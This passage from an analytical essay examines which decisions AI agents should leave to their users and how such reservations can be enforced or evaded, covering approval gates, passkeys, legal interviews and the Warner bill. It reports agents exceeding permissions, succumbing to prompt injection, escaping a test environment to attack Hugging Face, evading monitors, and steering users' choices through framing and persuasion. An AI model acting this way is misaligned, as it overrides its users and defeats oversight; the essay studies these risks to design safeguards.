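The law can also make a commitment reversible for a few days. The Cooling-Off Rule from the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, does this for certain sales made at a buyer's home or workplace, or at a temporary location such as a hotel room. A homeowner who agrees to a new roof on a Friday normally has until midnight on Tuesday to cancel for a full refund, without giving a reason. The seller must tell her about this right at the time of the sale and give her a cancellation form.

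The rule would rarely help the user of an AI agent, because it excludes sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone, as well as real estate, insurance and securities. European Union law is more useful because it gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, though not from made-to-order goods or hotel bookings for fixed dates.

A cooling-off period also protects a buyer only if she knows she has bought something. If her agent receives the seller's notice and files it without telling her, the period can end before she hears of the purchase. A period designed for AI agents should start when the user learns of the commitment. If she then says nothing, an ordinary purchase such as a sofa can stand, but a reserved decision should not take effect without her approval. Otherwise, the agent would decide for any user who was too busy to respond.

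### A cost rule for approval gates

Most of what an agent does needs a simpler test. One possible rule, offered as an illustration and not as a published standard, is that the agent should ask the user when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *r* is the share of the loss that the user can recover, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. The left side is the loss she can expect from letting the agent go ahead. In the table, an interruption costs $2.

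| Decision | *p* | *L* | *r* | Expected loss | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refundable order | 0.05 | $40 | 0.9 | $0.20 | Proceeds |
| A lease | 0.05 | $12,000 | 0.2 | $480 | Asks |
| The same lease, with a much better agent | 0.0001 | $12,000 | 0.2 | $0.96 | Proceeds |

A wrong order costs the user $4 after the refund, and one order in twenty is wrong, so the expected loss is 20 cents per order. Preventing that loss is not worth $2 of the user's attention.

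The computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should weigh the expected loss from acting against the expected loss from asking. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended this kind of reasoning to long tasks, in which an early mistake can ruin every later step. Their model places checks where they minimise the total time the user spends confirming, finding errors and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, it cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that a stuck agent can search for an answer itself before asking. In its model, the number of failed searches before the agent asks depends on the cost of a human answer and the wait for it.

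Fixed rules are simpler but interrupt the user more often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises always getting approval for irreversible actions, in which it includes purchases. For a thousand refundable orders like the one in the table, following that advice would cost $2,000 in interruptions to prevent $200 of losses. The guide also treats reversibility as all or nothing, whereas *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a way to screen agents' actions, treats it as a matter of degree, similar to *r*.

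The cost rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and the most important one, the agent's error rate, is hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that an agent chooses the wrong lease no more than once in 10,000 times, a company would need about 30,000 leases without an error. No user will sign that many, and a tenant may not discover for months that her lease was a mistake. The recoverable share also changes over time. A purchase that is 90% refundable becomes nonrefundable when the return period ends.

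A deeper limitation would remain even with better data, because a sufficiently accurate agent may proceed without asking, whatever finite value the user puts on a loss. The agent in the table stops asking about the lease once its error rate falls below about 1 in 4,800. If someone values the loss from wrongly donating a kidney at $1 million, with nothing recoverable, the agent would stop asking at 1 in 500,000. Proceeding without asking is sensible for a lease, which the law lets a tenant delegate entirely. A reservation does not depend on the error rate *p*, so it still applies as agents improve.

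A designer who set *L* at infinity for kidneys to save the rule would already have decided that the kidney belongs to the user. The agent would then always ask if it had any chance of being wrong, but the formula would add nothing to the designer's decision.

### Which commitments to reserve

Permanence alone is too broad a test. The two questions for drawing up a list limit it to commitments where someone else is entitled to have the user act personally, and to irreversible, life-shaping choices that have no best answer until the user commits to one.

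The table applies these questions to commitments outside voting, family law, wills and medicine. The classification is a judgment, and several entries could move.

| Commitment | What she could get back | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 refundable order | Most of the price | Cost rule |
| A twelve-month lease | Her freedom to move, at a price | Cost rule |
| Charitable gifts up to a yearly limit | Nothing | Express permission |
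| A new life insurance beneficiary | Everything, if she learns of it while alive | Express permission and prompt notice |
| Resigning from a job | Perhaps a similar job elsewhere | Borderline |
| Giving her home to one of her children | Nothing, unless the child agrees | Reservation |
| Guaranteeing a relative's large debt | Nothing, unless the lender agrees | Reservation |
| Revealing a secret that would change her relationships | Nothing | Reservation |
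| Renouncing her citizenship | Usually very little | Reservation |
| Giving an agent authority she can never revoke | Nothing | Nobody should enforce it |

American law already bars people from delegating one irreversible commitment, renouncing their citizenship. A citizen abroad who wants to renounce must appear in person before a consular officer and cannot do it by post, online or through an agent. The requirement ensures that she takes part in a decision she will probably never be able to reverse.

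The guarantee shows why the amount of money at risk does not determine whether an agent should decide for her. Investing $200,000 in an index fund risks a similar sum, but the choice of fund has a reasonably good answer and she can sell tomorrow. With the guarantee, she has to weigh loyalty to her brother against her own security, and there may be no best answer until she decides what kind of sister to be.

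Reserving these decisions for the user would rarely inconvenience her, because few people make more than a handful of such commitments in a lifetime. One risk is that a deadline will pass while she is out of reach. She can reduce this risk by deciding in advance and leaving the agent precise instructions to carry out. A list of reserved decisions also needs to prevent the agent from reaching the same result in small steps, such as a series of modest gifts.

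### What users say they want to keep

*A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports that 95% of participants in a workplace survey wanted a human to confirm every critical business decision before an agent acts. Interviewees gave examples such as spending above a set limit, choosing a long-term supplier and anything that affects employees. The figure is less informative than it looks because nearly anyone would want to confirm a decision described as critical. The disagreement is over which decisions are critical.

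People are more divided about concrete tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and stated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. The share of answers wanting none was highest for mental health and emotional support, at 31.8%, compared with 10.4% for travel.

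Respondents who wanted some help described how it should work, and only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly kept approval, a veto or the final say for the human. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour AI that does much of the work under human authority, but this figure only modestly supports the claim about authority. It may understate how many respondents wanted that authority, because nobody asked them directly about approval and some may have taken it for granted.

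A small experiment suggests that people care more about approving an agent's actions once it has acted without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use the agent OpenClaw for five tasks and rate each one. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and 2.50 when it recommended an internship. All 20 mentioned the lack of a confirmation step. One thought the agent should have stopped for a review even though the student had told it to send the email.

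Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for users' regret that an agent went further than they would have authorised, even if it did the job well. They trace it to the agent acting without a preview or permission, and found it even when the action was easy to undo, as when the agent saved a schedule as a file without telling the student. Users trusted the agent least, and most wanted to approve its actions, on the email task. Pochampally and colleagues suggest this is because an email is both irreversible and visible to outsiders, but their study design cannot separate the two. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, 3.70, so some of the regret may have been disappointment with the result.

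Stated preferences are a weak basis for a list of reserved decisions. People who answer a survey don't have to live with the interruptions they ask for, and on the deliberation site Habermolt, most users never corrected an opinion their agent submitted. Wheeler and colleagues covered no civic or legal areas, so their results do not show what people think about delegating a vote or a marriage.

The surveys also don't distinguish gates from reservations. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, trust in the agent was strongly associated with wanting more automation, and people who had already used AI for a task also wanted more automation. How much a task affected someone's identity or long-term well-being had no clear independent association with the automation they wanted. Much of the reluctance may therefore be about errors, and could shrink as agents improve. To find out which decisions people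 want to reserve, researchers would have to ask whether they would still want to choose if the agent would choose exactly what they would have chosen.

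## How a reservation can be enforced

An agent can still guarantee a relative's debt on its user's behalf even if that decision is on a list of reserved decisions. Suppose the woman whose brother wants a $200,000 business loan tells her agent to "help him with whatever the bank wants". The agent opens the bank's guarantee form and fills in her name, address and income. The last page has a "Sign" button under a declaration that she will repay the loan if her brother does not.

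Suppose also that a legislature has reserved such guarantees to the guarantor. English law has no such reservation, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal accepted that a chain of emails ending with a broker's typed name could be an enforceable guarantee. With a reservation in place, something could stop the agent at five points.

| Point | What arrives there | The check | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
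| The model | Her instruction and the bank's form | Whether training has taught the agent to stop here | A refusal, a question or a click |
| The software around the model | The proposed click | Whether the agent has permission for it | The click goes through, waits for her or fails |
| The credential | The declaration and a request to sign it | Whether someone used her key, and how | A signature or none |
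| The bank | The signed declaration | Whether she is the guarantor, understands and is willing | Acceptance or rejection |
| The law afterwards | A dispute and whatever records survive | Whether she made the declaration herself | A valid or void guarantee, and somebody who pays |

### Training the model to stop

A company can train its model to refuse a reserved act or to ask the user first. In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator, its first browsing agent, on 607 tasks that involved risky actions such as sending emails and making purchases. Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average. If it asked about guarantees at the same rate, it would have signed about 80 of every thousand without asking.

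OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. OpenAI's developer guide says Astra is more likely to ask a question when the user's answer could materially change the result. That rule suits an approval gate but not a reservation. An agent that has read ten years of the woman's messages may be almost certain that she would guarantee the loan. Her answer is then unlikely to change the result, so under this rule the agent has no reason to ask.

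OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the product's extra safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

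Outsiders may also try to make the agent sign. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email, such as an invisible instruction to complete every form the lender sends. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so about one attempt in 480 succeeded, down from one in 27. If that rate held outside the tests, a fraudulent lender who sent the same email to 100,000 agents could still succeed with about 210 of them.

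Anthropic's browser extension for Claude, launched in August 2025, asked users before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* warns that the model may rely on instructions it finds on a website. Under Google's developer guide, that model can mark an action as needing confirmation, and developers may not bypass the request.

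Most of these tests measure whether an agent does something its user did not want, not how often it would refuse a user who clearly tells it to make a reserved decision. Companies could train models to refuse such instructions, as they already do for requests for help with fraud. But a user who dislikes the refusal can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain.

### Permissions the agent cannot grant itself

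A separate program can check each of the model's actions against a list of permissions. It might let the agent read the bank's messages and fill in forms, but never press "Sign" on a guarantee. This works only if the agent cannot edit the list, so the list and the password that protects it must be stored where the agent cannot reach them. Only the user should be able to change most permissions, but even she must not be able to let the agent make a reserved decision.

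The bank can also enforce permissions through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service. The bank issues the agent a token, a string of characters that allows only certain actions, so the woman does not need to share her password. She can cancel the token at any time. If the bank issues no token that allows signing guarantees, the agent cannot sign a guarantee this way.

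Many agents bypass this system. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take over a browser where the user is already logged in, or use the cookies that keep her logged in. The agent then appears to the bank as the customer and can do whatever she can do.

Even if the agent cannot edit the list of forbidden acts, the software enforcing it has to recognise those acts. This can be difficult, because the last button on a form may say "Continue" when the declaration appeared two pages earlier. An agent that cannot press the button may still be able to email the bank in the user's name, and under the English ruling an email might be enough. Anthropic's extension initially blocked financial websites altogether, which is more reliable but also stops an agent from checking a balance.

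Agents can break through software limits too. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. More than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. An agent helping with a loan is much less likely to attack anything, but the permission program on a home laptop is probably much weaker than a laboratory's test environment.

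### Signatures that need a person

A bank can ask for a digital signature that requires a person to do something. The usual method for logging in is WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. When the woman registers, her phone creates two linked keys, keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one. Each later check has four steps:

1. The bank sends a random number to her phone.
2. The phone asks her to do something, such as touch the screen or show her face.
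3. The phone signs the random number with the private key, together with the bank's web address and a record of which check she passed.
4. The bank uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from her phone.

The record in the third step covers two checks. User presence means that somebody interacted with the device, usually by touching it. User verification means that the device also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. The bank learns only that the check succeeded, so her brother can pass the check too if he knows the PIN.

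Banks often run this check only at login. An agent that takes over afterwards can sign the guarantee without another touch, so the bank needs to repeat the check for the declaration itself. Even then, the phone normally asks her only to confirm her identity. She has to learn from the bank's page or her agent that she is guaranteeing a loan, and the agent may control what is on the screen.

The bank also depends on the device to report the check accurately. Developers test websites with virtual authenticators, programs that can report a successful face check when nobody is there. An agent could fake the check this way if it managed to register such a program as her passkey. The bank can require proof of the device's type, but many passkeys synchronised between devices do not supply it.

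European Union law sets a higher standard for a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signatory must be a natural person, which rules out an AI agent. The signature must identify the signatory and reveal any later change to the document. There must also be a high level of confidence that she can use the signing key "under [her] sole control". An approved provider certifies her identity, and certified hardware protects the key.

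If a user gives her agent the PIN for her electronic signature, she no longer has sole control of it in practice, but the bank will still receive a signature that looks valid. EU law lets member states set stricter signing requirements for particular acts. German law, for example, has traditionally required a private person's guarantee to be signed on paper rather than electronically.

Payment protocols for agents use signed mandates, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as one way to show outsiders the limits of an agent's authority. In the September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A shopper who will be away signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as running shoes for under $120 by Friday, and the agent buys when it finds a match. A separate payment mandate shows the card network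 that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

An intent mandate is fine for buying shoes, but if it also covered guarantees, the woman could approve "any loan my brother needs up to $200,000" and the agent would choose which debt she guaranteed. A law that reserves the giving of guarantees to the user should therefore accept only her signature on the exact declaration.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
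|---|---|---|
| User presence | Somebody touched the device | Who it was |
| User verification | Somebody passed the PIN, fingerprint or face check | Whether that person read anything |
| Qualified signature | Her certified key signed this exact text | Whether she had shared access to the key |
| Cart mandate | Her key approved these items at this price | Whether she considered any others |
| Intent mandate | Her key approved the conditions | Which item she would have chosen |

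At best, this evidence shows that she acted. She could put her house at risk with the same gesture she uses to unlock her phone dozens of times a day, so a signature doesn't show whether she understood the guarantee or had decided to give it.

### A private interview

The bank, or someone acting for it, can find out by asking her. English law already encourages this. Under *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge*, a 2001 House of Lords decision, a bank should take precautions whenever a guarantor has a non-commercial relationship with the borrower, such as being a wife or sister. Otherwise, it may be unable to enforce the guarantee if the borrower pressured or misled her. Usually, a solicitor meets her face to face without the borrower, explains the risks in plain language, makes clear that she has a choice, and then confirms this to the bank in writing.

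The Canadian province of Alberta is stricter. Under its Guarantees Acknowledgment Act, most guarantees by individuals have no effect unless the guarantor appears before a lawyer. The lawyer must be satisfied that the guarantor understands the guarantee, and then issues a certificate.

Legislators and judges made these rules because husbands, brothers and lenders sometimes pressure people into guarantees, but the rules also guard against an agent's influence. The solicitor can see her in a private room, with her phone outside, and ask her to explain without help what will happen if the business fails. If she understands that she could lose her house and still wants to help her brother, the solicitor should accept her decision, even if it seems unwise.

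Other institutions check different things:

- Polling station staff establish who the voter is and then leave her alone.
- A registrar hears both partners consent to the marriage. Many English register offices also see each partner separately when the couple give notice.
- A clinician can ask a patient to explain an operation in her own words.
- Witnesses to a will usually confirm only the signature.
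- An American notary generally checks identity and willingness. A German notary must also find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and read the document aloud to them.

An interview can fail because the solicitor rushes it or because the woman repeats reasons that her agent prepared. An earpiece or smart glasses could also let the agent prompt her during the interview. A video call is even less reliable, since the solicitor cannot see who else is listening and an AI system can imitate a face and a voice. If the bank replaces the solicitor with an AI agent to save money, one agent may certify answers that another wrote.

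Interviews also take time and money, which is a good reason to keep the list of reserved decisions short. Half an hour with a solicitor is reasonable before someone guarantees $200,000, but far too much for a grocery order.

### What the law can do afterwards

Suppose every check fails. Six years later the brother's business collapses, the bank demands $200,000, and the woman says that her agent signed without her. The bank loses its security if the law treats the guarantee as void, but she may lose her house if the law upholds it.

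Making guarantees signed by software void would have most of its effect long before anyone went to court, because banks would have a good reason to pay for the interview. But the rule would also tempt a guarantor who had signed herself to claim that her agent had signed. Alberta's certificate suggests letting the bank rely on a lawyer's certificate unless the bank knew that something was wrong.

Declaring an act invalid does little good when nobody can identify or reverse it. Officials cannot find one person's vote in a secret ballot and remove it, and a surgeon cannot return a donor's kidney. In these cases courts can only punish someone or award damages afterwards, so the checks before the act have to be stronger.

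The company that supplies the agent is often the best party to hold liable, because it can correct a fault for all its users at once. It should have a defence if the user deliberately removed the agent's safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies may use contracts to disclaim responsibility for what their agents buy, though courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that makes the user responsible for everything. It also recommends logs of what an agent did, when and why, which could help show whether the user authorised an act.

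### The Warner bill

US Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released in June, would impose legal duties on agents and the companies that supply them (Warner, 2026). It would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an agent, which could manage their interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, which could include a very big bank.

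An agent would have to:

- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departing from her directions and reasonable expectations
- use her data only for the services she has delegated, and never for advertising
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request
- pass its authority to another company's AI system only with her express, specific and revocable permission

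The user could not waive these duties. Companies would have to register with the FTC, which could remove violators from the register. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

The draft does not reserve any act for the user. The provision that comes closest lets the FTC set the scope of delegated access in specific commercial settings, given the risks to privacy, financial security and personal safety. The FTC might be able to use this power to bar agents from giving guarantees, but it would not have to, and the power would hardly cover voting or marriage.

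The duty to avoid foreseeable harm might sometimes have a similar effect. A guarantee can harm the guarantor, so an agent might have to refuse to sign one even if its user told it to. But that depends on the risk. If the agent had good reason to think the brother's business was sound, it could probably sign, whereas a reservation would still forbid it. The draft gives an agent no more access than its user has, so a bank could at least still send every guarantor to an interview with a solicitor.

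Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The woman with the guarantee most needs to know when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle either question.

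In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology can yet meet the draft's requirements. Records of an agent's actions may not reliably explain why it acted, and an honest mistake about a user's wishes can be hard to distinguish from disloyalty. She also notes that the draft does not address the harm of handing over the thinking, which would occur even with a perfectly faithful agent. She does not present this as a criticism, since a consumer protection bill could hardly settle which abilities people should keep.

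### The claimed right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues, who mention Warner's draft as close to their own work, argue for a strong presumption that a user entitled to use a service should be able to use it through an agent. To restrict agents, a service would have to identify a concrete risk and show that no milder measure would work and that the restriction's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Fraud, server costs, safety and other people's privacy could justify a restriction, but protecting a platform's market position could not.

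Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to a browser, which a website does not get to choose for its visitors. They also compare it to a medical surrogate, and argue that blocking the surrogate blocks the patient's authority. One objection is that platforms are allowed to stop people from sharing an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something she might otherwise have paid for, whereas the platform does not lose a customer when a user shares an account with an AI agent.

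*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) adds an economic argument. A user and an agent company may put a lot of work into adapting an agent to one platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, it can demand a share of the benefit once the work is done. The user and the company expect this and invest less. An unconditional right to delegate would solve that problem, but the agent company would then have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people.

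Zhang and Xu therefore propose to protect only certified agents, which must meet standards including authorisation, security and auditing. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated. Users could revoke the agent's authority, and the agent would have no right to bypass login checks, CAPTCHAs or payment security.

These arguments are persuasive for shopping, where a platform may want to keep out an agent because it compares prices too well, but they do not justify delegating reserved decisions. Zhang and Xu describe the right as a choice about how to exercise a privilege that the user already has. For a reserved act, doing it personally is part of the privilege. A voter's right to mark her own ballot does not include a right to have someone else choose for her. The comparison with surrogates is also limited, because a surrogate acts only when the patient cannot,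 and in English law no surrogate may vote or marry for her even then.

Pattison and colleagues want evidence of harm before a service may restrict agents. This could make it hard to reserve an act such as signing a guarantee, because an agent that signs exactly as its users would have done may cause no measurable harm. Pattison and colleagues do accept that some places online, such as support groups, may exceptionally be kept for humans. The law could add a short list of reserved acts to that exception. Legislators should write the list, because a platform with that power might use it to stop agents from cancelling subscriptions.

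### Costs for disabled users and for privacy

Some people cannot pass the checks that show a person is present. A man with paralysed arms may use an agent for everything he does on screen. If his bank requires him to touch a phone or visit an office, it may be asking for something he cannot do. The bedridden woman in Florida who could not sign her voter registration form had the same problem decades before AI agents existed.

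A reservation requires the user to decide, but they could confirm the decision with their voice, their eyes or a switch instead of their hands. A solicitor could come to their home, and their agent could then submit the declaration they have approved. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which read a guarantee aloud without deciding whether to give it. Institutions should offer these alternatives to everyone, so that nobody has to prove a disability to get them.

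A reservation is much harder to enforce when only the agent can interpret what a person is trying to say. A solicitor, for example, cannot easily separate the person's answer from the agent's prediction of it. Repeating the question on another day would help, as would using a second system that has never seen the person's messages. In some cases nobody will be sure whether the answer is the person's own, and a strict rule could deny them a choice that other people have.

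Checking that a user is present also creates information about her. WebAuthn reveals fairly little. It uses a separate key for each website, so companies cannot match a customer's accounts by comparing keys, and her fingerprint stays on her device. A qualified signature reveals much more because it has to identify her. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify the people they act for, but would let an agent show only that someone has authorised it where the user could have stayed anonymous.

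Records of what an agent did raise a similar problem. The records that Warner's draft requires could help the woman prove that she never signed the guarantee, but they would also prove how someone voted, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent. Warner exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, but a controlling husband who can demand the record can also forbid his wife to have it deleted.

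### When the agent is far more capable than its user

Making agents much more capable would affect each of these checks differently. Training could become the best protection if it reliably produced agents that respected reservations, but people would have to be able to tell whether it had. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. Its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so they do not show that it does so unprompted. Still, finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is now weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

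The permission program is the method least likely to keep working. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An agent with that ability could probably bypass a program on its user's laptop if it tried. Permissions that the bank enforces on its own servers are harder to bypass, but they are also software and may have flaws that an agent could exploit.

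A key in separate hardware should hold up much better, because even a very intelligent agent can't feasibly guess a well-made private key. The agent's easiest way around it is to ask the woman to touch the device, perhaps while she believes she is approving something else. The agent also can't attend a meeting in a private room unless someone brings it in. A good solicitor will notice if she doesn't know what she is signing, but may miss that her agent has spent a month persuading her to sign.

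Legal liability constrains companies and banks however capable the agent is. But someone has to discover and prove what happened, which becomes difficult if the agent keeps the records.

Several checks are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the agent wrongly tries to sign a guarantee in one case in 500, and the permission program fails to block one such attempt in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the agent wrongly signs a guarantee in one case in 50,000. But if the agent can get around the program whenever it tries to sign, the rate is one in 500, the same as without the program.

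A hardware key and a private interview therefore add more protection on top of training than a permission program does, because an agent cannot get past either of them through skill with software. A rule that makes the guarantee void without the interview gives the bank a reason to insist on one. Together, these measures would stop an agent from signing without the woman's knowledge, but she could still arrive at the solicitor's office already convinced by her agent, understand the risk, and sincerely say yes.

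## How a reservation can be evaded

A woman who arrives at the solicitor's office already convinced by her agent still has the legal right to decide, but the agent may have made most of the decision for her. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the same problem in companies, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with no time to study a proposal has formal authority over it, but the subordinate who wrote it often has real authority.

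An agent can gain real authority over a reserved decision in at least seven ways. In most of them, the principal still signs, taps a button or says yes.

### Approving without judging

Programmers provide the best data on approval, because a coding agent may ask them for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

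The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes do not easily explain why testers caught fewer commands later in a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change over longer periods among people who repeatedly review code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin, and barely changed for two agents with few repeat reviewers. The code may have improved, but reviewers who worked with several agents mostly became more lenient towards each by a similar amount, which suggests that the reviewers changed too.

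In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had stopped reading approval requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Other users read the request but can't tell what approving it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

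People judge some proposals more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single requests, perhaps because a plan describes something they have a view on. A bank that wants a guarantor's real approval should therefore tell her that if her brother's business fails, she will owe up to $200,000 and could lose her house. The question should also look different from the prompts she dismisses every day. Software such as Anthropic's automated check can judge whether a command will delete a database, but it could not answer the bank's question for her, because a reservation leaves her to decide whether to guarantee her brother's debt.

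People who think carefully about a decision may still defer to an agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative and asked whether it should expand or end an advisory programme. Each analyst worked with a coding agent and made four choices along the way, such as whether to give every farm equal weight. Each choice had two defensible options, and a secret coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

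*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. When they explained their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it. Asking a user whether a decision was really hers is therefore a weak check.

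Wright points out that real farmers might have resisted more than analysts with no farming experience. Following an adviser is also fairly harmless when both options are defensible. But some decisions are reserved because neither option is better until the person commits to one, and the experiment suggests that an agent could easily sway such a choice.

The researchers recommend that an agent ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for each side, according to a Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Asking first would have left a record of the analysts' original views, though it would not have stopped them from switching. If the guarantor said no on Monday and yes after an hour with her agent, a solicitor who knew this could ask what had changed her mind.

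### Controlling the options and the summary

When the agent argued for one final recommendation, the share of analysts who chose it rose by an estimated 17 percentage points, an effect that chance could explain. But the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysts seem to have settled much of the outcome earlier, when they chose what to measure and how.

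In *Does the human still make the decision?*, a government software developer who writes as benjosaur describes the same problem in public consultations. Officials may choose a policy themselves after AI sorts thousands of responses into themes. But the choice of themes affects which policies look reasonable, so the officials decide less than they appear to.

An agent can have this effect without hiding or inventing anything. Suppose a patient with a painful knee asks her agent to summarise three treatments, and she gives the most weight to whichever one it lists first.

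| The summary starts with | Operation | Injections | Physiotherapy | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | Much less pain for 85 in 100 | Much less pain for 60 in 100 | Much less pain for 50 in 100 | Operation |
| Risk | Serious complications for 3 in 100 | Serious complications for 1 in 200 | No serious complications | Physiotherapy |
| Disruption | Eight weeks off work | One day off work | Twenty half-days of appointments | Injections |

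All nine descriptions of the same three treatments are true, and she makes the choice herself each time. But whoever decides which row she reads first largely determines which treatment she chooses.

Most people are less easily led than this patient. In the shopping experiments reported in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), changing the order of the products shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points, and persuasive nudges shifted them by 9.9. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser offered people identical options but varied which one they described as the existing arrangement, and people favoured whichever option had that label. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes a version of the experiment in which language models had to divide a budget between car and highway safety. The models also showed considerable bias towards the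 existing arrangement.

AI agents can be easier to sway than the people they advise. In the shopping experiments, some changes in ratings, prices or nudges shifted the agents' choices by more than 90 points. Newer models may be harder to sway, but a seller who knows an agent's weaknesses could still get a product onto the user's shortlist, and the user would see only the list, not how the product got there. An agent's expectations can also distort its analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that some agents, given the same numbers with a different description, ran more analyses and used evidence selectively until it supported the conclusion they already favoured.

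For a reserved decision, the list of options and the main facts should come from someone other than the agent. Ballot papers already work this way, because officials list every candidate. A hospital could give every patient a page that compares treatments on the same points, and the agent would be allowed to explain the page but not replace it. Nobody publishes a list of the people a user might leave her house to, so when writing a will she could ask another company's agent what the first one left out, though the second agent might overlook the same things.

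### Persuasion

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American election experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about six minutes of conversation shifted support by nearly four points. Scientific American puts the shift at a couple of points and calls it "not a huge effect", though it was larger than political advertisements usually achieve. Across the four experiments, roughly a third of the effect lasted for more than a month, which would leave a little over one point of a four-point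 shift.

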